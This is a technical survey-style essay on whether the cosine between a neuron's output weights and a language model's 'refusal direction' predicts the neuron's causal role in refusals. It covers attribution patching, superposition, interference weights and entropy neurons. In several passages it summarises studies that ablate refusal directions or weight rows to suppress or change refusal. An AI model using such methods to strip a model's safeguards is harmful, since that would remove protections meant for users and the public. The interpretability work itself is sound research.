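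Direct contributions also measure how much of the refusal direction a short list of components can explain. In the decomposition by Siu and colleagues, attention blocks made the largest individual contributions, while MLP blocks made smaller ones that were more spread out across layers. The selected blocks were 28% to 48% of all blocks before the reading point and supplied 50% to 63% of the refusal direction. The rest came from blocks that individually contributed too little to be selected. If contributions are this spread out across blocks, they are probably even more spread out across single neurons.

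### The first-order total effect

The direct contribution stops at the residual stream. To estimate the effect on refusal itself, let R be a number that measures refusal on a given prompt, such as the log-probability that the reply starts with a typical refusal word. Changing the neuron's activation by δ changes the stream by δw. Let g be the gradient of R with respect to the stream at that layer and token, which is the vector that lists how fast R changes as each coordinate of the stream changes. For a small δ, the change in refusal is approximately

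ΔR ≈ δ(w · g) = δ × ‖w‖ × ‖g‖ × cos(w, g)

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which researchers call attribution patching when they use it to estimate the effects of components. *AtP* (2024) reports that, for a pair of prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all the model's components.

The formula has the same form as the direct contribution, but with g in place of r. The gradient g varies with the prompt, layer and token, while r is fixed. Ranking neurons by alignment score replaces cos(w, g) with cos(w, r) and treats δ and ‖w‖ as equal for all neurons. If the ranking covers several layers, it also treats the gradient's norm as equal across them. The score predicts total effects well only where r and g are nearly parallel and activation differences are comparable.

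How well the alignment score predicts cos(w, g) depends on how close r and g are to parallel. If write vectors are spread evenly over all directions in d dimensions, a neuron's cosines with r and g each have variance 1/d, and their covariance is cos(r, g)/d. Their correlation across neurons is therefore cos(r, g). If r and g have a cosine of 0.9, the alignment score accounts for 81% of the variation in cos(w, g). If their cosine is 0.5, it accounts for 25%. These figures don't include the effect of differences in activation.

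At the last layer, the gradient has a simple form. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, derives it for the loss on the first word of a refusal. With the sign reversed, so that it points towards refusal, it is

g = u_refuse − (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …)

where u_refuse is the output embedding of the refusal word, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, weighting each word's output embedding by the probability that the model gives it. The first term is the same for every prompt that calls for the same opening word. The sum varies, because the model's other candidate words depend on what the user asked.

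This formula also reveals a problem with using log-probability to measure refusal. Collecting the terms for the refusal word gives

g = (1 − p_refuse) × (u_refuse − ū)

where ū is the weighted average embedding of all the other words. If the model is already 99% certain to open with the refusal word, the gradient is only 1% of the vector in brackets. Every neuron then seems to have almost no effect, on exactly the prompts where the model refuses most firmly. Researchers often avoid this by measuring the difference between two words' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Apart from the final normalisation, the last-layer gradient of that difference is u_refuse − u_other on every prompt, so a fixed direction works well there. In earlier layers the gradient also depends on how all the later layers respond, and this can turn it far from r.

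#### How accurate is the approximation?

Switching a neuron off isn't an infinitesimal change, so the formula has an error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand it to second order. For a single neuron, the leading error is

½δ²(wᵀHw)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of R with respect to the stream. It measures how much the gradient itself changes as the state moves along w. In 14 combinations of model and task, mostly for attention heads, the average error on the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The error came mainly from the rest of the network's response. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature that mattered.

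Estimates for single neurons can be much better than this. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) changed every neuron in three layers of Gemma 2 9B, one at a time, and compared the measured effects with the estimates. They used three language tasks, such as completing a fact, but none that involved refusal. On these tasks, the absolute error summed over neurons was only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total absolute effect, probably because one neuron moves the stream much less than an attention head does. However, the errors on a single prompt often had the same sign, so they don't reliably cancel when a researcher adds up the estimates for many neurons.

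Older results were less encouraging. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimated effects of connections between components explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects.

One known cause of failure is attention that is close to all or nothing. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score has risen by about log(1/α), or about 7 for a weight of 0.001. The weight barely changes near the starting point, so the gradient there does not predict the later jump. This may matter for refusal if a neuron acts by making a later head attend to a different part of the request.

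### Four ways to rank neurons

The two formulas suggest four possible rankings, each of which uses more information than the one above it in this table:

| Ranking | Formula | What it needs | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | s | Weights and r | Write-vector length, activation, later layers |
| Dot product | ‖w‖ × s | Weights and r | Activation, later layers |
| Activation-weighted contribution | Δa × ‖w‖ × s | Also a forward run on each prompt | Later layers, effects through other directions |
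| Gradient times activation | Δa(w · g) | Also a backward pass on each prompt | Curvature, interactions between neurons |

The dot product accounts for the length of the write vector, which the cosine ignores, but not for the neuron's activation. In a gated MLP, a short write vector can go with large activations, as the rescaling described earlier shows, so the dot product could give a worse ranking than the cosine.

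Weighting by activation solves that problem and would put neurons A and B in the right order, but it still gives zero to any neuron whose write vector is perpendicular to r. Suppose g has length one and a cosine of 0.9 with r. A neuron C that is exactly perpendicular to r can still have a cosine of up to 0.44 with g. If C has a cosine of 0.10 with g, a write vector of length 1 and an activation difference of 4, its first-order effect is 0.4. Neuron B's would be about 0.18, provided the part of its write vector perpendicular to r has no component along g, yet the first three rankings all put C last.

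Gradient times activation would find neuron C, because the gradient accounts for every route from the neuron to the refusal score, including routes through other directions. It also includes compensation by later layers, as long as they respond smoothly to small changes. The method can fail when neurons are redundant. If either of two neurons is enough to make the model refuse with near certainty, a small change to one makes almost no difference, so both get low scores even though removing both would have a large effect.

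The gradient can also be computed in several ways. Arora and colleagues prefer a version that treats attention weights, normalisation factors and part of each gate as constants. This excludes any effect a neuron has by redirecting attention. Even so, on subject–verb agreement it found better circuits than a more compute-intensive method that averages the gradient over ten points between two activations.

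### Cosine against inner product in sparse autoencoders

A 2026 experiment by Naihin and Stambler appears to support ranking by cosine. They were designing sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into features. Standard versions detect a feature by the dot product between its direction and the state. They tested whether the cosine, which ignores the state's length, better indicates a feature's causal importance.

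For each feature, they computed the cosine and the inner product between the model's state and the feature's direction on a set of tokens. They then removed the part of the state along that direction and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. They counted the cosine as the better predictor for a feature if it correlated more strongly with this change than the inner product did.

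In Qwen3-8B, the cosine did better for about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. The proposed explanation is that normalisation removes the state's length before later layers use the state. A separate test without autoencoders supports this. At layer 18, swapping the directions of two tokens' states changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths. In three models with LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, the cosine did better for about 90% of features in shallow layers but only 40% to 57% in deep ones.

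The cosine's advantage is smaller than it appears. When the comparison covered only tokens whose states had similar lengths, the cosine had the higher correlation for 40% to 70% of features. Much of the overall advantage therefore came from differences between long and short states. These percentages also don't show how much higher the correlation was. However, the design favoured the inner product, because the inner product is exactly the size of the part removed.

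However, the experiment scores activations against feature directions and doesn't involve neuron weights. Its cosine compares a fixed direction with the model's state, so it changes from token to token, whereas the alignment score compares two fixed vectors. The two cosines also leave out different lengths. Normalisation removes the length of the whole state, but not the differences between the neurons that contributed to it. If one neuron's output doubles, the state turns towards that neuron's write vector, and rescaling the state afterwards doesn't turn it back. The length of the write vector and the size of the activation therefore still matter for neurons, even if the length of the state hardly matters for features.

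A comparable experiment for refusal would ablate the neurons in a layer one at a time on a fixed set of prompts, then test whether the alignment score or the activation-weighted contribution better predicts the effects.

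## How superposition lets one output vector serve several purposes

A neuron's output weights can align with the refusal direction even when the neuron serves a different purpose. The residual stream carries many more kinds of information than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. A neuron that writes along one direction therefore also writes along the directions that overlap with it.

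### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property that a network represents, and in the simplest picture each feature has its own direction. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as linearly representing more features than the activations have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks trained to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then recover the list.

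Take a stream with two dimensions that has to carry three features. Their directions can point 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine between any two of the directions is −0.5. To recover the features, a later component takes the dot product of the state with each direction and sets negative results to zero.

| Active features | State | Dot products with f₁, f₂, f₃ | Recovered strengths |
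| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, recovery is perfect. With two, each is recovered at half strength, and with all three, they cancel completely. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

A real stream has far more room, but it can't avoid overlap either. At most 2,048 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions, and a single layer of the example model from earlier has 6,144 write vectors. For n vectors in d dimensions, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least

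(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

which here means a typical overlap of at least 0.018. This is simple geometry and holds whatever the neurons do. It's also a small number, so crowding alone doesn't explain an overlap of 0.3.

Two features may overlap more because they are related in meaning and share part of their direction, or because they almost never occur together, so the overlap does the network little harm. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network on two sets of 100 features, with only one set in use at a time. The connections between features from different sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. So a large overlap isn't good evidence that two features work together.

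### A neuron that writes legal disclaimers

Suppose a neuron writes exactly along a "legal disclaimer" direction d, which the model uses when it is about to add a warning such as "this is not legal advice". If d has a cosine of 0.3 with the refusal direction r, the neuron's alignment score is also 0.3, even though the neuron has nothing specifically to do with refusal. In a 2,048-dimensional stream, that score is more than 13 standard deviations from zero, and it would be higher than the top neuron's in all seven models that Kazemi and colleagues ranked.

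A disclaimer neuron can still contribute to refusal if its write vector overlaps with the refusal direction r. If the write vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with r, an activation of 4 adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 along r. A dedicated refusal neuron whose write vector has length 1 and points exactly along r adds the same amount with an activation of 1.2. A later component that reads along r receives only the total, so both contributions affect it in the same way. If the disclaimer neuron fires strongly on legal questions, it might therefore help cause the model to refuse some that it should answer.

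The argument assumes that the later component reads exactly along r. Suppose it reads along r − 0.3d instead. Then the disclaimer neuron has no effect on it, because

d · (r − 0.3d) = 0.3 − 0.3 = 0

The new reading direction still has a cosine of 0.95 with r, so the component loses little sensitivity to refusal. Training could plausibly find this correction when an overlap causes frequent mistakes. It couldn't correct for every feature, because the stream has too few dimensions for one direction to avoid overlapping with all of them.

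The same arithmetic applies if the model's actual refusal direction is perpendicular to d, but the measured direction includes some of d because of the choice of prompts. The measured direction can have a cosine of 0.95 with the actual one while the disclaimer neuron, which is irrelevant to refusal, still scores 0.3.

#### When the overlap is idle

The overlap does nothing on prompts where the neuron stays silent, as the disclaimer neuron might on requests for help with a crime.

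The disclaimer neuron's contribution along r may also have no effect if later components ignore small inputs. Suppose a later neuron responds only to the amount by which the state's component along r exceeds 2. On an innocent question about leases, where nothing else writes along r, the disclaimer neuron's 1.2 has no effect. On a borderline request, other components might already supply 1.5. The total is then 2.7, so the later neuron's response is 0.7, whereas it would be zero without the disclaimer neuron. An experiment that used only innocent questions would miss this effect. So would one that used only requests the model refuses emphatically, if its measure of refusal were already close to its maximum.

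Later layers may respond to a vector's size in a more complicated way than a simple threshold. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. So adding 1.2 along r may have a different effect from adding 5, not just a weaker one, and that effect may depend on what else is in the residual stream.

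Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, but a neuron's write vector wasn't selected this way, so the effect may be much milder for neurons. Hewitt replies that directions found by gradient descent are no less natural than differences of means, and that anyone who disagrees should define "natural" precisely. That's a fair challenge, but the experiments show only that such directions exist, not how often a trained neuron writes along one. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

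### Overlapping directions and neurons with several triggers

Overlap between directions in the residual stream, as with the disclaimer and refusal directions, affects the alignment score very differently from polysemanticity, where a single neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Discussions of superposition often conflate the two.

Superposition and polysemanticity can each occur without the other. The disclaimer neuron may respond to only one kind of text and still overlap with refusal, because the overlap is in its output vector. In a two-neuron layer with two features whose directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the layer has no superposition, because the feature directions are perpendicular and there are only as many features as dimensions.

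*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron's output adds the word "John" in both cases, so looking only at its triggers can miss what it does. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention "John". The neuron's activation is negative in both cases, so a score not corrected for this would have had the wrong sign.

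A neuron with several triggers is a problem for the alignment score because it adds the same write vector to the residual stream whichever trigger activates it. If a neuron fires on both explosives and fireworks displays, a score of 0.2 describes its push towards refusal equally well in both cases, but does not show that half of those pushes happen on harmless prompts. Feng and colleagues studied neurons that are linked to a model's remarks about being tested and also write partly along refusal directions. Shared triggers, overlapping directions or both could explain why these neurons do both.

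In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that well-trained models with no spare capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more, and superposition in both places would cause so much interference that correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites results from a method that splits a model's weights into functional parts, which showed fewer active parts in the MLP layers than neurons. Even if this conjecture is right, the disclaimer problem remains, because neurons that each have a single clear function would still write along directions that overlap in the stream.

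### Interference weights

The plain dot product w · r is the strength of a connection, meaning how much one unit of the neuron's activation changes what a later component reads along r. Researchers calculate many such strengths by multiplying the matrices between two components, and call them "virtual weights". When the residual stream carries more features than it has dimensions, some virtual weights are by-products of features sharing that space. Olah's team call these "interference weights". They can look meaningful in isolation, but they do little for the model's performance or slightly harm it, often because the features they connect rarely occur together.

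In the example with three features in two dimensions, each feature has a connection of 1 to itself, which is the only kind the task needed, and a connection of −0.5 to each of the other two.

In that example, we could separate out the interference by discarding the smaller numbers. Olah and colleagues show why this fails in general. They first squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions, then built a harder case with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where the network had to compute combinations of its inputs. There, the real and interference weights overlapped in size. They had seen the same overlap in an earlier study of a small language model, for a feature that responds to base64, a text encoding. If neurons' connections to refusal behave similarly, no cutoff on the alignment score could cleanly separate real connections from interference.

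They also trained pairs of networks from different random starting points. In the simpler set-up, the real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. A similar comparison could test the disclaimer example by measuring the cosine between the disclaimer and refusal directions in several independently trained models, which doesn't require matching up their neurons. A cosine near 0.3 in all of them would suggest a systematic overlap, whereas 0.3 in one and −0.1 in another would suggest an accident of packing. A systematic overlap could still come from the prompts, so the measurements should also use different prompt sets.

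#### Interference in a trained language model

The toy networks did not show whether language models contain such weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, then expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and output words. They measured each weight's effectiveness, or how much it changed the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, or whether removing it made the predictions better or worse.

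The clearest example involves the token "IN". Its largest direct connection to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set, so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. It seldom has much effect, because other parts of the model strongly suppress "utions" in the same contexts. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the token's most effective connections, which promote plausible capital-letter endings, such as the "E" that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

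Virtual weight and effectiveness also vary by very different amounts. For the connections from "IN", the median virtual weight was about a third of the maximum, while the median effectiveness was 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. If the same holds for neurons and refusal, sorting neurons by alignment score would rank them by a quantity that varies fairly little and would not show the enormous differences in their effects.

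Large weights can also mislead when their effects cancel. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from the position of the token in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs almost exactly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The weights that matter are negative, and they keep the feature from firing on other whitespace. A researcher who looked only at the largest weights would conclude that the feature tracks position.

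In other cases, the largest weights are the right ones to look at. A feature for Chinese text has its strongest connections to pieces of Chinese characters and to the Chinese full stop, and these connections improve the model's predictions. Sorting them by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list. Turner and colleagues conclude that large weights aren't inherently misleading but don't guarantee importance. Across the whole model, measured effect was a much better guide than size to which weights could be removed. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights increased prediction error by only 0.01 nats, on a model whose training error was about 3.3.

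This model is tiny, and its 256-dimensional stream has to serve 4,096 tokens. Interference may be less severe in wider models, but there is some evidence of it in a large one. The team cite earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which many virtual weights went unused over millions of tokens, because the features they connected were never active together.

#### Harmful connections can still cause refusals

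The relevant measure for the alignment score is whether a connection affects refusal, not whether it improves predictions. A connection that makes predictions worse is interference by this definition, but it may still explain why a model refused. If the disclaimer neuron causes a model to refuse harmless questions about leases, the connection is both harmful and causally important. Filtering out interference would remove the weights that explain the mistake.

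Whether a connection "does little" also depends on the text used to measure it. An idle connection becomes active if an unusual input combines two features that never occurred together in training, and Olah's team mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail. They think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore interference weights, or at least that these matter much less than real ones, but say they aren't fully convinced. An auditor who wants to know what a model might do on untested inputs has more reason to care about an idle overlap than a researcher who wants to explain ordinary refusals, although the alignment score is the same for both.

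### Evidence that most neurons have one main job

In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. If they are right, the disclaimer neuron is a more realistic example than a neuron with a dozen unrelated triggers.

Arora and colleagues' grammar circuit was about as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features. They also traced a multi-step reasoning task in which the model must get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons corresponded to particular steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. This is causal evidence, but the team chose the neurons using activations and gradients, so the result doesn't show whether write vectors alone would have led them to the same ones.

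Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the exact figure depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing.

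The essay also disputes that superposition caused the early examples of polysemantic neurons. Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an image model with almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. In Cammarata's account, neurons that seem to mix topics usually began by detecting one concept and then came to detect neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

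*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of a newer Qwen model, reports that most neurons have a single function or one that clearly dominates, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's expert sub-networks to zero on each pass raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. An aligned neuron that fires only weakly on refused prompts therefore probably contributes little to refusal. But the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, and it could hide a larger effect on refusal, which is a small part of what the model does.

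Many neurons still remain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If 286,000 neurons wrote vectors of equal size in random directions in a 5,120-dimensional stream, their combined contribution along r would typically be about 7.5 times the length of one neuron's output. The disclaimer neuron, with an output of the same length, would add 0.3 times that length. Real write vectors aren't random, and much of this background may be the same on every prompt, but the estimate shows that one neuron's overlap can be small compared with the combined overlap of many others.

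#### Related jobs are the difficult case

Shone and Dunlap studied both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which gives some support to scoring neurons in one layer against a refusal direction measured in another.

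However, this evidence concerns neurons that serve unrelated purposes, and the concepts most likely to be confused with refusal are related to it: recognising harm, apologising, urging caution and adding a disclaimer. A neuron that promotes two of these would count as clean in Shone and Dunlap's tally, and Cammarata's estimate also allows a neuron to have small functions related to its main one. So even if neurons are mostly single-purpose by either standard, a researcher could still be unsure whether a high score reflects refusal or a related concept.

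If the 2026 findings hold up, labels become more reliable. A researcher who finds a neuron with a score of 0.3 could inspect the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, label it "legal disclaimers", and have good reason to trust the label. This would help to weed out neurons that score well for the wrong reason. (inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.)

We can't tell from a neuron's label how large its effect is. If a neuron is labelled "legal disclaimers", we still don't know how strongly it fires on the requests a model refuses, or whether later layers respond to the part of its output that lies along r. Even a neuron correctly labelled "refusal" might supply only a thousandth of the push toward refusal. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" and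 reports that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. But in a steering experiment the researcher chooses how much of the vector to add, and the neuron's own activation on refused requests may be far smaller than that amount.

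## Paths through later layers and paths that bypass the neuron

A neuron's alignment score depends only on the vector it adds to the residual stream, not on what later layers do with that vector. A search by score can therefore produce a false negative when a neuron scores near zero but later attention heads or MLP layers turn its output into a refusal signal. It can also produce a false positive when a neuron scores high but removing it makes little difference, because a later component cancels its output or other components write the same signal.

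### How an unaligned neuron can cause a refusal

Imagine an early neuron that fires on the word "poison" and writes along a harmfulness direction h, perpendicular to the refusal direction r. An attention head has to carry the neuron's output from that token's stream to the last token's. The head multiplies the earlier token's vector by a fixed matrix M, called its OV (output–value) matrix, scales the result by an attention weight α, and adds it to the last token's stream. Leaving normalisation aside, the neuron's contribution along r at the last token is

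α × a × (r · Mw)

If the neuron's activation a is 3, its write vector w is the unit vector h, α is 0.5, and M maps h to 0.8r, the neuron's indirect contribution is 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Its alignment score and direct contribution are both zero.

Since r · Mw depends only on weights, a researcher could extend the alignment score to neurons that act through one head. But the attention weight still depends on the prompt, and the number of paths grows quickly with the number of heads per path. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 paths through one head and about half a million through two. Paths through later MLP layers have no fixed matrix because those layers are nonlinear.

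Research on attention heads supports this division of labour. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) distinguishes heads that shift their attention to the harmful word in a request from heads that write refusal-related signals while the model generates its reply. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examines the later part of the route and reports that refusal vectors obtained in different ways act through similar circuits, which need only about 10% of the connections between the model's components.

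#### A head with a small direct contribution

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) describes a false negative among attention heads. Frank measured how much each of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B contributed directly to refusal words, using 120 pairs of politically sensitive and neutral prompts. One head in a middle layer ranked 292nd and supplied less than 1% of the direct contribution. But when Frank swapped head activations between the paired prompts, this head showed the strongest combined effect of the ten candidates tested. Switching it off also reduced the direct contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank checked. Frank calls it a gate because it helps start a process that later heads amplify.

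Swapping the gate's activation closed only about 1.1% of the measured gap between sensitive and neutral prompts in one direction and 0.3% in the other. So the example shows that ranking components by direct contribution can place a causal one far too low, but not that it can miss one with a large effect. Frank found similar gates in Phi-4-mini, where switching off the gate weakened three of five later heads, and in Gemma 2 2B, where it weakened two of three.

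#### Features upstream of refusal

The gradient method described earlier can also find components perpendicular to r. Here the measure of refusal is the state's component along r at the last token in a middle layer, and the gradient shows which additions to an earlier layer's state would increase that measure.

A 2025 forum study used this method on Gemma 2 2B, with sparse autoencoder features in place of neurons. The highest-ranked features depended on the request. For a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, they included features for death and infectious disease. Adding the infectious disease feature to the early state made the model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered, and its refusal mentioned a dangerous pathogen. Adding r itself produced a refusal without this specific concern. The researchers used only three prompts, which they wrote to be close to the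 boundary between refusal and compliance, and they doubted that the method would give such clear features for other prompts.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the route on more requests. They identified important features for seven kinds of harmful request in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They treated features important for all seven kinds as refusal features, and the others as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many randomly chosen features reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

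This is good evidence that harm features drive refusal features. We can't use it to estimate how many important features an alignment search would miss, because every candidate was among the ten features in its layer with the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction.

### Neurons that act through normalisation

A neuron can affect the output even if no later component reads the direction it writes along. The best-known examples are entropy neurons. Researchers had noticed that these neurons, found in the last layer of GPT-2 models, had unusually long write vectors but hardly changed the score of any particular word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later explained what they do.

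The team found about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream that the output matrix maps almost to zero, so they have little direct effect on the scores of any of the roughly 50,000 possible output tokens. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions, which makes the stream's vector longer. The final normalisation step then divides the vector by a measure of its size, which shrinks everything else in it.

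If a model has only two candidate words, with scores of 4 and 2, it gives the first a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron then doubles the length of the stream's vector, normalisation halves the scores to 2 and 1. The first word's probability falls to 73%, but it is still the more likely word.

To confirm this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They measured the total effect by letting the normalisation respond, and the direct effect by holding its divisor constant. The two effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons the total effect was substantially larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. The team found entropy neurons in several model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Transformers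 Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in versions of GPT-2 without normalisation, ablating the top three entropy neurons barely changed the model's error.

Ranking neurons by their effect on individual words would put entropy neurons near the bottom. A researcher can still find them in the weights by looking for a long write vector that lies mostly in the ignored directions. The cosine with r measures neither the vector's length nor how much of it lies in those directions.

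A neuron perpendicular to r can lengthen the stream's vector and so weaken the refusal signal that later layers receive. To weaken it by 10%, the neuron's output would have to be about half as long as the whole stream's vector, which is probably rare for a single neuron in a middle layer. An entropy neuron in the last layer could change the probability of a refusal word but would rarely change which word is most likely. Measuring log-probability would therefore reveal its effect, but counting refusals would show little effect if the most likely word is always chosen.

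### When removing an aligned neuron changes little

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that a small fraction of attention heads in reasoning models, which it calls refusal suppression heads, work against refusal. Heads like these could cancel what an aligned neuron writes, but the neuron isn't a false positive just because they exist. As with the two cancelling neurons described earlier, removing the neuron still changes the total unless the head subtracts less in response.

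The other possibility is that many components write along r, so losing one hardly matters. The most detailed evidence comes from the ICML 2026 study by Siu and colleagues, which found that a minority of blocks supplied 50% to 63% of the refusal direction. Removing r from the stream at a single point suppresses refusal, so to choose these blocks, they looked for a small set of attention and MLP blocks where removing r from the outputs had the same effect. They started with every component before that point and repeatedly dropped the one that made the least difference. The final sets contained 10 to 13 blocks (28% to 48% of the components) and retained 88% to 101% of the original effect across four models.

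They then removed r only from the components outside the final set. This had almost no effect in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4-mini, with success rates of 1.6% and 3.3%. In Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-4B the rates were 17.8% and 34.6%, which suggests more redundancy. The excluded components had supplied 37% to 50% of the refusal direction, so the first two models lost much of the direction with almost no change in behaviour. Refusal may require only a certain amount of the signal, or later blocks may have compensated for the loss.

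When an earlier stage of the search stripped r from all the remaining candidates, sparing any one of them changed almost nothing. This shows that one block writing along r can't restore refusal by itself. It doesn't establish redundancy, because it doesn't show what happens when a researcher strips r from one block and leaves the others intact, which is the relevant test for a false positive.

The final sets aren't unique either. Siu and colleagues often had to choose between blocks that had almost equally small effects. When they repeated the search and broke these ties at random, 8 to 12 components appeared every time, while others varied between runs without much change in the result.

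#### MLP blocks that always push towards refusal

Most of the selected MLP blocks wrote towards refusal about as much on harmless requests as on harmful ones. Attention blocks distinguished the two kinds of request much better. An aligned neuron in one of these MLP blocks might therefore push towards refusal by a constant amount without helping the model decide which requests to refuse.

This could also explain an odd result in Qwen3-4B. The intervention was about 10 percentage points less effective when it left out the two MLP blocks with negative contributions. For example, a block that adds 2 along r on harmless requests and 1.5 on harmful ones contributes −0.5 to the difference of means. It still pushes towards refusal by 1.5 on a harmful request, and stripping r from its output removes that push.

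#### Redundancy across layers

In a 2026 forum study of Llama 3.1 8B, the author argues that refusal is redundant across layers. The author computed a separate refusal direction for each of the 32 layers and removed each direction from its own layer's state. This almost eliminated refusals on 100 harmful requests. Omitting the removal at the layer whose direction had worked best by itself made no difference, so the author concluded that no single layer is necessary.

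That conclusion is too strong, because each layer's state includes everything earlier layers wrote. If the researcher skips one layer, the intervention at the next layer can still remove most of the signal, provided the two layers' directions are similar. The result shows that the intervention can work without being applied at every layer. To show that refusal doesn't depend on a particular layer, the researcher would have to remove only what that layer writes and check whether the model still refuses.

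#### Different neurons with the same effect

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, provide evidence closer to the level of neurons. They used two attribution methods to find rows of weight matrices whose removal would make a model refuse harmful requests more often. In Llama 3.1 8B, 78% of the top rows chosen by one method belonged to the MLP's two input matrices. Setting such a row to zero removes a neuron's gate vector or linear input vector, which makes the neuron's activation zero. Most of these edits therefore switch off single neurons.

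Of the rows that either method placed in its top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both sets, yet removing either set increased refusal. For one method, the team also tried removing the same number of random rows from each layer. Refusal of hate-related requests was 81% with the chosen rows removed and 27% with the random rows removed. Across five kinds of request, the difference ranged from 46 to 77 percentage points. So the choice of rows matters, but very different sets can increase refusal. The edits also increased wrongful refusals on a harder test of harmless requests, from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

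Eswar and colleagues don't claim that any of these rows is necessary. They also didn't measure alignment, and neurons that suppress refusal could well have low or negative alignment scores. But their result makes it risky to treat any one list of important neurons as *the* refusal mechanism.

### Filtering aligned features by intervention

Two autoencoder studies start with features whose directions are close to the refusal direction, then use interventions to find which of them affect refusal. A feature's direction corresponds to a neuron's write vector, so these studies test alignment as a first filter.

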